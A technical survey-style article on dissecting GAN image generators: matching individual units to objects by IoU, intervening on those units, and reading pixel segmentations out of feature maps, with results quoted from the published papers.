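# Dissecting generative adversarial networks: removing, inserting and rewriting what a generator draws

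## What a GAN generator is and what it means to dissect one

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce convincing images. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how much a picture resembles a real photograph. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. Neither network receives labels describing what the pictures contain, yet a generator trained on photographs of churches learns to put doors in walls and trees on grass. Dissecting a generator means looking for the parts of its internal computation that correspond to the doors and trees, then changing those parts to check whether the doors and trees change too.

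The method began with classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published "network dissection", a procedure for matching individual pieces of a classifier to visual concepts. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the procedure to generators and added experiments that force pieces of the network on and off. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier and a generator with one set of tools. In the same year, researchers went from changing what happens inside the network for one image to rewriting the weights behind every image.

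GANs were among the leading methods for generating images when this work started. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) named three leading approaches: autoregressive models, variational autoencoders and GANs. It did not include diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, but by 2025 these had replaced GANs as the usual starting point for general image generation. Research on GANs continues on a smaller scale. In *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues removed the training tricks that a well-known GAN had accumulated and gave it a more modern network design. They reported that the result, R3GAN, beat the original on several standard datasets and compared well with diffusion models.

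### Generator, discriminator and latent vector

The generator is trained to produce pictures that, as a set, are statistically indistinguishable from the training photographs. No one can write down a formula that tests for this, so the discriminator learns the test. In the version of the loss that Karras and colleagues mainly used, the discriminator outputs a score, and its training raises the score for photographs and lowers it for generated pictures. Because both networks are differentiable, the score also provides a gradient for the generator, which gives the direction to change each of its weights so that its pictures score higher. Training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator is discarded at the end.

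Another reason Bau and colleagues studied the generator is that it has to hold everything needed to draw the whole scene, while a discriminator only has to detect whatever separates real pictures from fake ones, which could be a small flaw in texture.

The generator's random input is called the latent vector, usually written z. In the models discussed here, it has 512 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution and none with a preassigned meaning. In the older of the two architectures, z is the only input, so the same vector always produces the same image.

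### Layers, feature maps and units

Between the vector and the picture sits a stack of convolutional layers. Each one takes in a stack of grids of numbers and puts out another stack. To compute one number in one output grid, the layer looks at a small neighbourhood (usually 3×3) around the same location in every input grid, multiplies each number there by a learned weight, adds the products up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ:

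$$a'_j(p)=\phi\Big(b_j+\sum_i\sum_k w_{ijk}\,a_i(p+k)\Big)$$

Here i indexes the input grids, j indexes the output grids, k indexes the positions in the neighbourhood, p is a location and b is an offset. A layer with 512 input grids and 512 output grids therefore has 512 × 512 × 9 weights, or about 2.4 million.

The whole stack of output grids is the layer's feature map. The grid for a single value of j is a unit (called a "channel" in many papers), and the numbers in it are its activations. Because the weights in the formula do not depend on p, a unit applies the same computation at every location in the scene. This is why it makes sense to ask whether a unit stands for trees in general, and why an experimenter can switch it on at one location and leave it alone elsewhere.

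### Progressive GAN

The original dissection experiments used Progressive GAN, which Karras and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Both of its networks start training on pictures of 4×4 pixels. Once they have settled, new layers fade in and double the resolution, while the older layers keep learning. This repeats until the pictures reach full size, so the networks learn large-scale structure first and fine detail later. Karras and colleagues often reached comparable quality two to six times faster this way, and the training was much more stable.

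The models that Bau and colleagues dissected came from the Progressive GAN team and draw pictures of 256×256 pixels. Bau and colleagues describe 15 convolutional layers, with these sizes:

| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | Pixels under one location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
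| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1×1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1×1 |

The 2018 paper counts only 14, because it leaves out the last layer, which does nothing except output colours.

Most of the experiments on churches take place at layer4, which has 512 units on a coarse 8×8 grid. Each location corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels, a sixty-fourth of the picture. Every later convolution mixes neighbouring locations, so a change at one location in layer4 also has some effect on pixels outside its block.

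### StyleGAN2

Later studies mostly turned to StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, built as a successor to their own StyleGAN. The latent vector no longer enters at the bottom of the stack. It first goes through a mapping network of eight fully connected layers, which turns it into another vector of 512 numbers, the intermediate latent vector. The convolutional stack itself starts from a learned 4×4 grid that is the same for every picture. What makes one picture differ from another is a set of multipliers, the styles, that each layer derives from the intermediate vector by a learned linear map plus an offset. Each input unit i of a layer gets one multiplier, and the layer applies it to its own weights before convolving:

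$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk}$$

Left alone, this could blow some signals up by a factor of ten or more, so a second step ("demodulation") scales the weights back for each output unit:

$$w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One consequence is that doubling all the styles of a layer at once does practically nothing. Only their sizes relative to one another matter.

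Demodulation came out of a small dissection of the original StyleGAN, which rescaled each unit's grid using that grid's actual mean and spread. Most of its pictures contained blobs that looked like water droplets. Even where the droplet was hard to see in the picture, Karras and colleagues found it in the activations, in every feature map from 64×64 upwards. They hypothesized that a strong local spike dominated the statistics and so let the generator set the signal strength everywhere else. When they removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared. They also dropped progressive growing, because progressively grown generators tended to fix details in certain positions, so that the teeth, for example, stayed aligned with the camera as a face turned.

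A style channel is one number that scales one unit across the whole picture, whereas an activation belongs to one location. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 style channels in a StyleGAN2 that draws 1024×1024-pixel pictures. Of these, 6,048 act on feature maps and the other 3,040 on small output blocks that convert feature maps to colour at each resolution.

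### What there is to find

Choose a layer and cut the generator there. Call everything up to the cut h, everything after it f, and the feature map at the cut r. Then

$$r=h(z),\qquad x=f(r)$$

where x is the finished picture. At layer4 of the church model, r is a block of 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers.

If x shows a tree, then in a Progressive GAN r must contain all the information about the tree's presence, location and kind, because f has no other input. This is not very informative, since the same argument applies to the 512 random numbers in z, and no one expects to find the tree by inspecting them. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how r encodes the tree. They wanted to know whether, at the locations where the tree will appear, the 512 units divide into a group that the tree mainly depends on and a remainder that hardly affects it. If so, the generator has something like an internal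 variable for trees. Objects could instead have emerged as pixel patterns, with nothing inside the generator that corresponds to them.

In StyleGAN2, the feature map r does not determine the picture by itself, because the layers after the cut also receive styles and random noise for fine detail. StyleGAN2 also builds the picture by summing colour images, one from each resolution, and those made before the cut reach the output without passing through r. The complete state at the cut is therefore r, the later styles and noise, and the sum of the colour images so far.

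Dissecting a generator also differs from dissecting a classifier in the direction of cause. A classifier starts with a photograph, so a unit that becomes active wherever there is a tree is responding to a tree that was already there. In a generator, the unit becomes active before there is any picture. Bau and colleagues give the example of unit 381 in a kitchen generator, which is active where lamp shades will appear. The unit is part of the computation that draws the lamp shades, and cannot be detecting them because there are none yet. On the *GAN Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write that in layer4 of a church generator, unit 365 "draws trees", unit 43 draws domes and unit 276 draws towers.

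A unit activates before the picture is finished, but that doesn't make it a cause of what appears there. Its activation might rise and fall with the trees even if later layers don't use it or other units produce the trees. The work therefore has two stages. The first scores how well a unit's active region matches an object's region in the finished picture, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two regions divided by the total area they cover. The second forces units to zero or to a high value and measures how much of the object disappears or appears.

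### The segmenter

Both stages require knowing which pixels show a tree in thousands of pictures. A separate network, the segmenter, labels every pixel with the things it belongs to. Bau and colleagues used a segmenter called Unified Perceptual Parsing, which was trained on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects. In the 2020 study it covers 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours.

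The segmenter is not very accurate. Bau and colleagues report a mean IoU of 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for object parts and 23.4% for whole objects. These means cover hundreds of classes and give rare classes as much weight as sky or building, so the segmenter probably does better on the common objects that the experiments rely on. Still, a unit that "matches trees" matches the regions the segmenter labels as trees, and those labels can be wrong. They are less accurate on bad pictures. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, the segmenter labeled regions as sky and ground. It also can't label anything outside its list of classes. Bau and colleagues found a living-room unit devoted to the white bars above and below some pictures, and the segmenter had no confident label for it.

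### The photographs

The photographs of churches, kitchens and bedrooms come from LSUN, a dataset that Yu, Seff and colleagues assembled at Princeton (*LSUN*, 2015). They collected candidates by searching Google Images for each category name paired with hundreds of adjectives. People labelled a small sample, a classifier trained on that sample labelled the clear cases, and the ambiguous pictures went into another round. Trained experts checked eleven of the object categories and found about 90% of the labels correct. A scene label such as "kitchen" covers the whole photograph and doesn't mark the stove or window inside it, so anything a generator learns about stoves comes from the pixels.

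Sources disagree on how many church pictures the dataset contains. Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper gives 1.26 million, but the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 126,227 training pictures of church exteriors and 300 more for validation. The smaller figure looks right, and the larger one seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The two sources agree on kitchens (2.21 million), and the catalogue's ten scene categories add up to 9.9 million pictures, close to the 10 million that Yu and colleagues reported. With 1.26 million church pictures, the total would be 11 million. So the church generator, which has been dissected more than any other, learned from roughly a tenth as many photographs as the 2020 paper suggests.

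### FID

One more measure recurs throughout this literature: the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which estimates how realistic a generator's output is. It passes a large set of real photographs and a large set of generated pictures through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records the classifier's high-level features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of features:

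$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. On LSUN churches StyleGAN2 scored 3.86, against 4.21 for the original StyleGAN.

FID is known to be weak at judging the shape of objects, which matters for dissection. Karras and colleagues show two cat generators with the same FID, 8.53, one of which produces correctly shaped cats noticeably more often. They attribute this to the classifier FID uses, because networks trained the way Inception-v3 was tend to rely on texture much more than shape. A generator can therefore score well when its cats have realistic fur but too many legs. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it can't measure whether a particular edit put a door in the right place.

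## Matching single units to objects

The first stage of dissection labels a unit "tree" or "sofa" if its active region overlaps that object's region closely enough. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed this overlap score for classifiers, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Generated pictures have no such outlines, so the segmenter has to supply them.

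### From feature map to label

Bau and colleagues label the units of a generator's layer in five steps:

1. Draw random latent vectors, generate a picture from each one and keep the layer's feature map. The IoU scores in the 2018 paper come from 1,000 pictures.
2. Run the segmenter on every picture. For each class c it produces a mask s_c(x), which is 1 at pixels that show the class and 0 elsewhere.
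3. Take one unit's grid and stretch it to the size of the picture. At layer4 this turns 8×8 numbers into 256×256, with interpolation filling in the values between the original points.
4. Pick a threshold t and mark every pixel where the stretched grid exceeds it.
5. Compute the IoU between the marked region and every class. The class with the highest score becomes the unit's label, as long as the score clears a cut-off (0.05 in 2018, 0.04 in 2017 and 2020).

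With the stretched grid of unit u written as r_u↑, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t)\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t)\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each pixel count is averaged over all images before the division, which differs from computing an IoU for each image and averaging the results. In an invented example, the unit and the class overlap on 30 pixels and together cover 60 in image A, while in image B they don't overlap and together cover 40. The pooled IoU is (30 + 0) / (60 + 40) = 0.30, but the mean of the two images' scores is (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. Pooling gives more weight to images where the regions are large. It also works with images that contain neither the class nor any marked pixels, for which a separate score would be zero divided by zero.

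For each object class, Bau and colleagues add four classes for the top, bottom, left and right halves of the object's bounding box. The 335 object classes in the 2020 study would produce 1,340 of these halves, probably most of its 1,452 "parts". A "part unit" may therefore match the top half of an oven rather than a named part such as the oven door.

### Setting the threshold

The 2018 and 2020 papers choose t differently. In 2018 Bau and colleagues picked a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class:

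$$t_{u,c}=\arg\max_t\frac{I\big(r_u^{\uparrow}>t;\;s_c(x)\big)}{H\big(r_u^{\uparrow}>t,\;s_c(x)\big)}$$

I is the mutual information between the two masks, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty in the pair. The ratio is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They chose the threshold on a separate set of pictures, so it wasn't tuned to the ones used to compute the score.

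In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule. Each unit gets one threshold for all classes, set so that its activations exceed it at 1% of positions across all pictures. The 2017 paper on classifiers had used 0.5%.

The 1% rule caps the IoU of any large class. The marked region covers 1% of all pixels, so if a class covers 20% of them, its IoU can't exceed 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, even when every marked pixel belongs to the class. A class that covers more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. The 2018 rule has no such cap, because the threshold can drop until the marked region is as large as the class. IoU scores from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale.

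The 1% rule, however, makes chance matches easy to exclude, because a marked region unrelated to the class has an expected IoU below 0.01. Under the 2018 rule the marked region can be much larger. If the region and an unrelated class each cover a tenth of all pixels, they will overlap on about 1% of pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053, just above the 2018 cut-off. For its comparison of scene types, the 2018 paper also required a pixel accuracy above 0.75, but this pair would pass that too, since they would agree on 82% of pixels. The weakest matches in the 2018 paper may therefore be due to chance.

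The threshold can also change which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied it for a classifier. A very tight threshold missed some objects, and a loose one gave units general labels such as colours, textures and large regions. For example, at the 0.5% level one unit matches paintings and another matches horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both is "brown".

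In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) split each unit's activations into several ranges, from lowest to highest, and labelled each range separately. They argue that looking only at the highest activations gives a partial view of the unit, and that IoU should be used with other measures. An IoU of 0.33 can come from a unit that is active on a third of every tree and nowhere else, or from one that covers every tree plus a surrounding area twice as large. To distinguish these cases, La Rosa and colleagues also report how much of the object the unit covers and how much of the unit's active region the object covers.

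### What the units match

Unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and the amount of clutter on them, and Bau and colleagues could see nothing obvious that the regions had in common except being tables. Unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 units in the living-room layer match sofas.

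The units' labels match the scenes the generators were trained on. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. A conference-room generator has separate units for a person's head and body.

If the two regions are equally large, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each lies inside the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises network dissection of classifiers for weak matches between units and concepts. It reports that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.30, few units in the most "interpretable" network pass 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit.

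Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement. A unit on an 8×8 grid can't follow the outline of a table leg, and the segmenter's mistakes at edges lower the unit's IoU further. A unit with a low IoU can still detect its object fairly well. In the classifier Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, unit 150 matches airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a threshold on its peak activation separates airplane photographs from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) on a dataset the classifier hadn't trained on. The complaint about unmatched units and concepts is harder to answer, because better outlines would not obviously fix it.

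A layer could hold the same information in any mixture of its units, so single units need not match objects. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether the match depends on the choice of units, on a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So in that classifier, the match between units and concepts came from training and would not appear equally in any set of mixtures.

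### Differences between layers and designs

In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer match objects. The exceptions are two units biased towards the ceiling, which may mean little because ceilings are nearly always at the top of the picture, and a unit that is always active there will score well on them. The variety of matched objects peaks between layer4 and layer6. From layer10 onwards, units mostly match materials, edges and colours.

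In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar peak at layer5 of a kitchen generator, where they counted 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. In the same study, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 classifier matched the most object classes. The difference probably arises because the two networks run in opposite directions, with the classifier ending in a decision about the scene and the generator in pixels.

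The large number of part units suggests that the kitchen generator builds objects out of pieces. The 1% threshold favours small regions, but it can't explain that number by itself, because with the same threshold the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matches 51 object classes and only 22 parts.

Bau and colleagues also compared layer4 in three versions of Progressive GAN. The first was a baseline, and in the second the discriminator also received a measure of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which helps it detect when the generator's scenes are too similar. This raised the number of object, part and material types that had a matching unit by more than 40%. The third version added pixelwise normalization, which rescales the activations at each location of the generator's feature maps to a standard size, and the number of matching units increased by 19%. Picture quality improved along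 with the number of matching units. With only three trained models, though, it is hard to say whether better generators tend to have more matching units or whether these two changes happen to improve both picture quality and the number of matching units.

The same happened at successive training checkpoints of a bedroom generator, where more units matched objects, the objects became more varied and the mean IoU went up. Some of this increase may come from the segmenter, which has more trouble labeling the low-resolution pictures from early in training.

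### Comparing the labels with human ones

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe all 512 units in layer4 of a living-room generator. Each worker saw the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and described those patches in one or two words. The workers wrote 3,728 descriptions in total, between five and nine for each unit.

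| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| Units that workers described | 512 |
| At least half of the descriptions used the same word | 201 |
| Of those 201, the method also gave a label (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of those 154, the method used the same word as the workers | 104 |
| Of those 154, most raters in a second round accepted the method's label | 149 |

Most of the 50 labels that differed were slightly more or less specific. For example, workers wrote "sofa", "window" and "picture" where the method gave "ottoman", "curtain" and "painting".

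Having 149 of 154 labels judged acceptable is a good result, but the check covered only units that people could already name. Workers didn't agree on a word for 311 units, about 60% of the layer. The method may have labelled some of those too, and the check doesn't measure how often such labels are right. The 2017 check on AlexNet also covered only units that people found interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people.

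Five labels failed the second round. In these cases, workers saw the 20 pictures that activated the unit most, while the method counted all 1,000. One unit highlights mostly sofas in its top 20 pictures and mostly ceilings in the larger sample, so the workers labeled it a sofa unit and the method labeled it a ceiling unit. Neither label is exactly wrong, because the unit seems to match different things at different activation strengths, as La Rosa and colleagues would expect.

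For another 47 units, people agreed on a word but the method had no confident label. One of these is the unit for white bars, for which the segmenter has no class. A class can also be too broad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that matches only the legs of wooden stools, which would score badly on "chair" because most of a chair lies outside its active region. They add that scoring one unit at a time misses any concept that a group of units represents jointly, and that finding such concepts requires a read-out from many units together.

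Unrealistic pictures cause a different kind of error by misleading the segmenter. Distorted bedrooms from WGAN-GP, which the Progressive GAN team had trained as a baseline, made some of its units appear to match sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed these false matches by leaving out units if the pictures that activated them most strongly were unrealistic, which they judged by a per-unit FID of 55 or more. They note that a suitable limit depends on the model.

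### Is IoU a good score?

By 2025 researchers were using many different scores to evaluate unit labels, often without explaining the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of these scores through two tests on vision and language networks. The first test randomly removes half of the marks showing where a concept is present. The second randomly adds false marks until the total doubles. Either change should worsen the score of the unit's correct label.

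IoU passes both tests, dropping for 93.6% of units after the deletions and for 99.8% after the additions. By contrast, the share of a unit's strongest activations that fit the label didn't drop for any unit when the researchers added false marks. A label can be too broad without lowering this score. If a unit is active only on cats and dogs, "animal" fits all of its strongest activations just as well as "pet". People judge roughly the same thing when they see only a unit's top pictures, as in the 2018 check, so raters there could easily have accepted labels that were too general.

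A better check would include pictures that activate the unit weakly or not at all, but most of those don't show the concept, so labelling gets expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to choose more informative pictures, which cut labelling costs about thirtyfold. Together with other savings, this reduced the estimated cost of a large human study from $108,000 to $720.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as a minimum requirement. For units whose correct concept they already knew, ordinary correlation picked out the right labels more reliably than IoU, scoring 0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that IoU loses information by turning activations into a yes or no, and that no single threshold suits every unit. They didn't test generators, but they think the same scores could compare a unit with what appears in a generated picture, though the effect of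 changing the unit's activation may matter more.

IoU also needs enough pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on the error in a measured score. With K candidate classes and n independent samples in which the unit is active or the class is present, the error has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying below

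$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,800 classes, 95% confidence and n = 1,000, this comes to about 0.075, above the 0.05 cut-off. The formula gives a worst case, and it doesn't apply directly to pixels, because neighbouring pixels aren't independent. Still, it suggests that a sample of 1,000 pictures is enough to trust an IoU of 0.34 but perhaps not one of 0.06. Scores for rare objects are the most uncertain, because pictures where the object is absent and the unit is inactive don't count towards n. Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the pictures many times and reporting every label that comes up often enough, so a unit like the sofa or ceiling one could keep both labels.

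### Windows without the window unit

A good match doesn't show whether the generator needs the unit to draw the object. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows, and Bau and colleagues tested it as a window detector. They compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows filled more than 5% of the picture with 800 that had no window that large. They predicted a large window whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 8.03, and were right 78.2% of the time.

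That is well above chance, but many pictures with large windows never activated the unit. The generator must be able to draw windows without it, and Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can also draw them. This is consistent with the finding that dozens of units match tables or sofas.

It also doesn't follow from the 78.2% that unit 314 draws windows when it is active. A unit that draws curtains, for example, would overlap with windows in many kitchens and could get the label "window" without helping to draw the glass or the frame. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the same objection for classifiers, where a match doesn't show what the network uses the unit for.

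## Reading a full segmentation out of the feature maps

A single unit can miss many examples of its object, and most units in the living-room layer had no name that people agreed on. The information may still be in the layer, spread over several units. From 2020 on, several groups therefore used many units together to label every pixel of a generated picture, and most needed no more than a few dozen hand-labelled pictures.

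### One vector per pixel

The usual procedure begins by keeping the feature maps of several layers, or of all of them, while the generator draws a picture. Interpolation stretches each map to the size of the finished picture, as in single-unit matching, and the stretched maps go into one stack. Each pixel p then has a vector that lists the activation of every unit at that point:

$$v(p)=\big(r_1^{\uparrow}(p),\;r_2^{\uparrow}(p),\;\dots,\;r_L^{\uparrow}(p)\big)$$

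Here r_l↑ is the stretched feature map of layer l, and L is the number of layers. Values from the coarse layers hardly change from one pixel to the next, and the fine layers add local detail.

These vectors are long. In *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) got 5,056 numbers per pixel from a StyleGAN, or 5.3 billion for a 1024×1024 image. They therefore trained on a random sample of pixels, with at least one from every labelled region.

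One way to get from vectors to labels is to group similar vectors and then name the groups. The other is to label a few pictures by hand and train a small classifier to predict a pixel's label from its vector. Even one labelled picture provides many training examples, one per pixel, although neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other.

### Clustering without labelled pictures

In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) clustered the vectors from StyleGAN's first layer with a 32×32 grid. They used spherical k-means, which sorts vectors into K groups by direction (the pattern of activations across units) and ignores their length (the overall strength of those activations). The clusters corresponded to eyes, nose and mouth in a face generator, and to beds, pillows and windows in a bedroom generator.

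No one labelled images for this, but Collins and colleagues chose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the resulting maps, which took a few minutes per generator. They judged the match with objects by eye instead of measuring IoU, so it is hard to say how accurate the clusters are.

*StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the full stack, with 6,048 units per pixel. It grouped pixels with Ward's method, which starts with many small clusters and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. A person then names the clusters and combines any that cover the same thing. The clustering and naming happen once for each kind of picture, and afterwards every pixel of a new picture gets the name of the nearest cluster.

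Clustering doesn't let the user choose the parts. The groups follow the largest differences in the activations, so a licence plate may not get its own group. Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, make this complaint about unsupervised part segmentation in general, which is why they label a few examples.

### Classifiers trained on a few pictures

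Galeev, Sofiiuk and colleagues (2020), in *Learning High-Resolution Domain-Specific Representations with a GAN Generator*, trained a decoder on StyleGAN's feature maps and called the result a "semantic projection". They labelled hair and background in 20 randomly generated face images, and car and background in 20 generated car images. The decoder has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the one in DeepLabV3+, a standard segmentation network. It produced reasonable hair masks after training on a single image and improved only slowly beyond ten.

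Their decoder contains convolutions, so it can use a pixel's neighbours as well as its own vector, and some of the accuracy could come from the decoder's own processing. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by giving their classifier, a small three-layer network, one pixel vector at a time. Ten separately trained copies of the classifier vote on each pixel.

The labels were also much finer, with 34 parts for a face and 32 for a car. One experienced annotator labelled 16 generated faces, 16 cars, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms. Each face took about 19 minutes, so all 16 took roughly five hours.

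Tritrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on StyleGAN2 faces with ten classes. Their scores are weighted IoUs, in which each class counts in proportion to the pixels it covers:

| Labelled faces | Classifier sees one pixel vector | Classifier also sees neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| 10 | 77.2 | 85.2 |

Using neighbouring pixels improves the score, more so with ten labelled faces than with one, but most of the score remains without them. A conventional segmentation network needed about 150 labelled faces to match the one-face result and about 500 to match the ten-face result.

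Faces are an easy case because the pictures are all aligned. With one labelled horse, the classifier often marked the rider as part of the horse, and it needed a few more examples to improve.

### From generated pictures to photographs

A photograph has no generator activations to read. One solution, used by Tritrong and colleagues, is to search for a latent vector whose picture looks like the photograph, then read the activations that produced that picture. The search is slow, and it fails on photographs unlike those the generator learned from. For example, a face has to be alone in the picture, centred and aligned.

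All three groups therefore also used the generator to make training data. They generated thousands of pictures, labelled them automatically with the read-out, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on them. That network takes any photograph as input and runs without the generator.

Tritrong and colleagues call this step "auto-shot" segmentation. Their network, trained on 5,000 generated faces, reached a weighted IoU of 84.5 on real faces, compared with 85.2 for the slow search. It was better on hair (84.0 against 79.2) and worse on clothes (15.5 against 23.6). Clothes barely affect the weighted score, so it can't be compared with the unweighted averages that other groups report. On photographs of cars, the auto-shot network averaged 52.2 over the parts and background, while an older network trained with full supervision averaged 58.7. The auto-shot network did worst on licence plates.

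Galeev and colleagues tested on 80 real photographs. With 20 labelled pictures in each case, using the generator instead of training directly on photographs raised the IoU from 0.82 to 0.88 for hair and from 0.90 to 0.96 for cars. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they started from random weights, the gain on cars was much larger, from 0.70 to 0.94.

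Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures for most of their experiments. Some came out badly, and the discriminator's score was an unreliable way to find them. Disagreement among the ten classifiers worked better, and dropping the 10% of pictures with the most disagreement raised the mean IoU on cars from 44.6 to 45.6. A network trained for segmentation on another dataset, with its last layer retrained on the same 16 labelled cars, scored 24.9. With 25 labelled cars, their method roughly matched a network trained on 2,600.

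Several of the other test sets have only 20 photographs, so small differences there mean little. The method also can't label things that the generator is unable to draw. Generated birds have blurred or invisible legs, which the annotator complained about, and the final network was poor at finding legs in photographs.

### A linear read-out

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, reduced the classifier to a single matrix T, with one row per class and one column per unit:

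$$S(p)=T\,v(p)$$

S(p) holds one score for each class, and the pixel gets the label with the highest score. Each row of T is a direction in the space of pixel vectors, and the corresponding score measures how far the pixel's vector extends in that direction. The classifier has no hidden layers, so it can't compute new features from those in the stack.

They trained T on 51,200 generated pictures for each of nine generators, covering Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. An ordinary segmenter supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that segmenter. On StyleGAN2 faces, the linear read-out reached a mean IoU of 79.7, and the better of two nonlinear read-outs reached 81.0. On StyleGAN2 churches, the scores were 37.7 and 38.7. The relative gap between the linear read-out and the better nonlinear one was below 4% for seven of the nine generators, and 6% to 8% for the StyleGAN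 bedrooms and churches.

The matrix also needs few labelled pictures. With 16, it kept 88% of its full score on faces, 78% on bedrooms and 73% on churches. With one, it kept 70%, 40% and 52% respectively.

Xu and Zheng then tried segmenting images without training T. They took the pixel vectors from 3,000 generated faces, scaled them to length one and averaged them within each class. Giving each pixel the class of the nearest average produced recognisable masks with rough edges. This fits the clustering results, since k-means can only find eyes and mouths if their vectors point in different directions.

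Tritrong and colleagues found much the same when they trained on one labelled face. A linear classifier scored 74.0 and one with two hidden layers scored 74.1, though the linear one was less accurate at the boundaries of hair.

### Do contrastive features do as well?

Training a generator may be unnecessary if the aim is only to segment photographs. In *GANORCON*, Saha, Cheng and Maji (2021) compared StyleGAN with a network trained by contrastive learning, which doesn't generate images. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs. They stacked this network's feature maps into one vector per pixel and used the same benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues.

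These mean IoUs use the simpler of their two classifiers for the contrastive features. "Direct" means reading the labels from the test photograph's features, which for StyleGAN requires the latent search. "Retrained" means training an ordinary segmentation network on automatically labelled pictures.

| Test photographs | StyleGAN, direct | Contrastive, direct | StyleGAN, retrained | Contrastive, retrained |
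|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 34 parts | 43.0 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| Faces, 8 parts | 63.3 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Cars, 20 parts | 51.5 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Cats, 16 parts | 15.9 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 30.5 |

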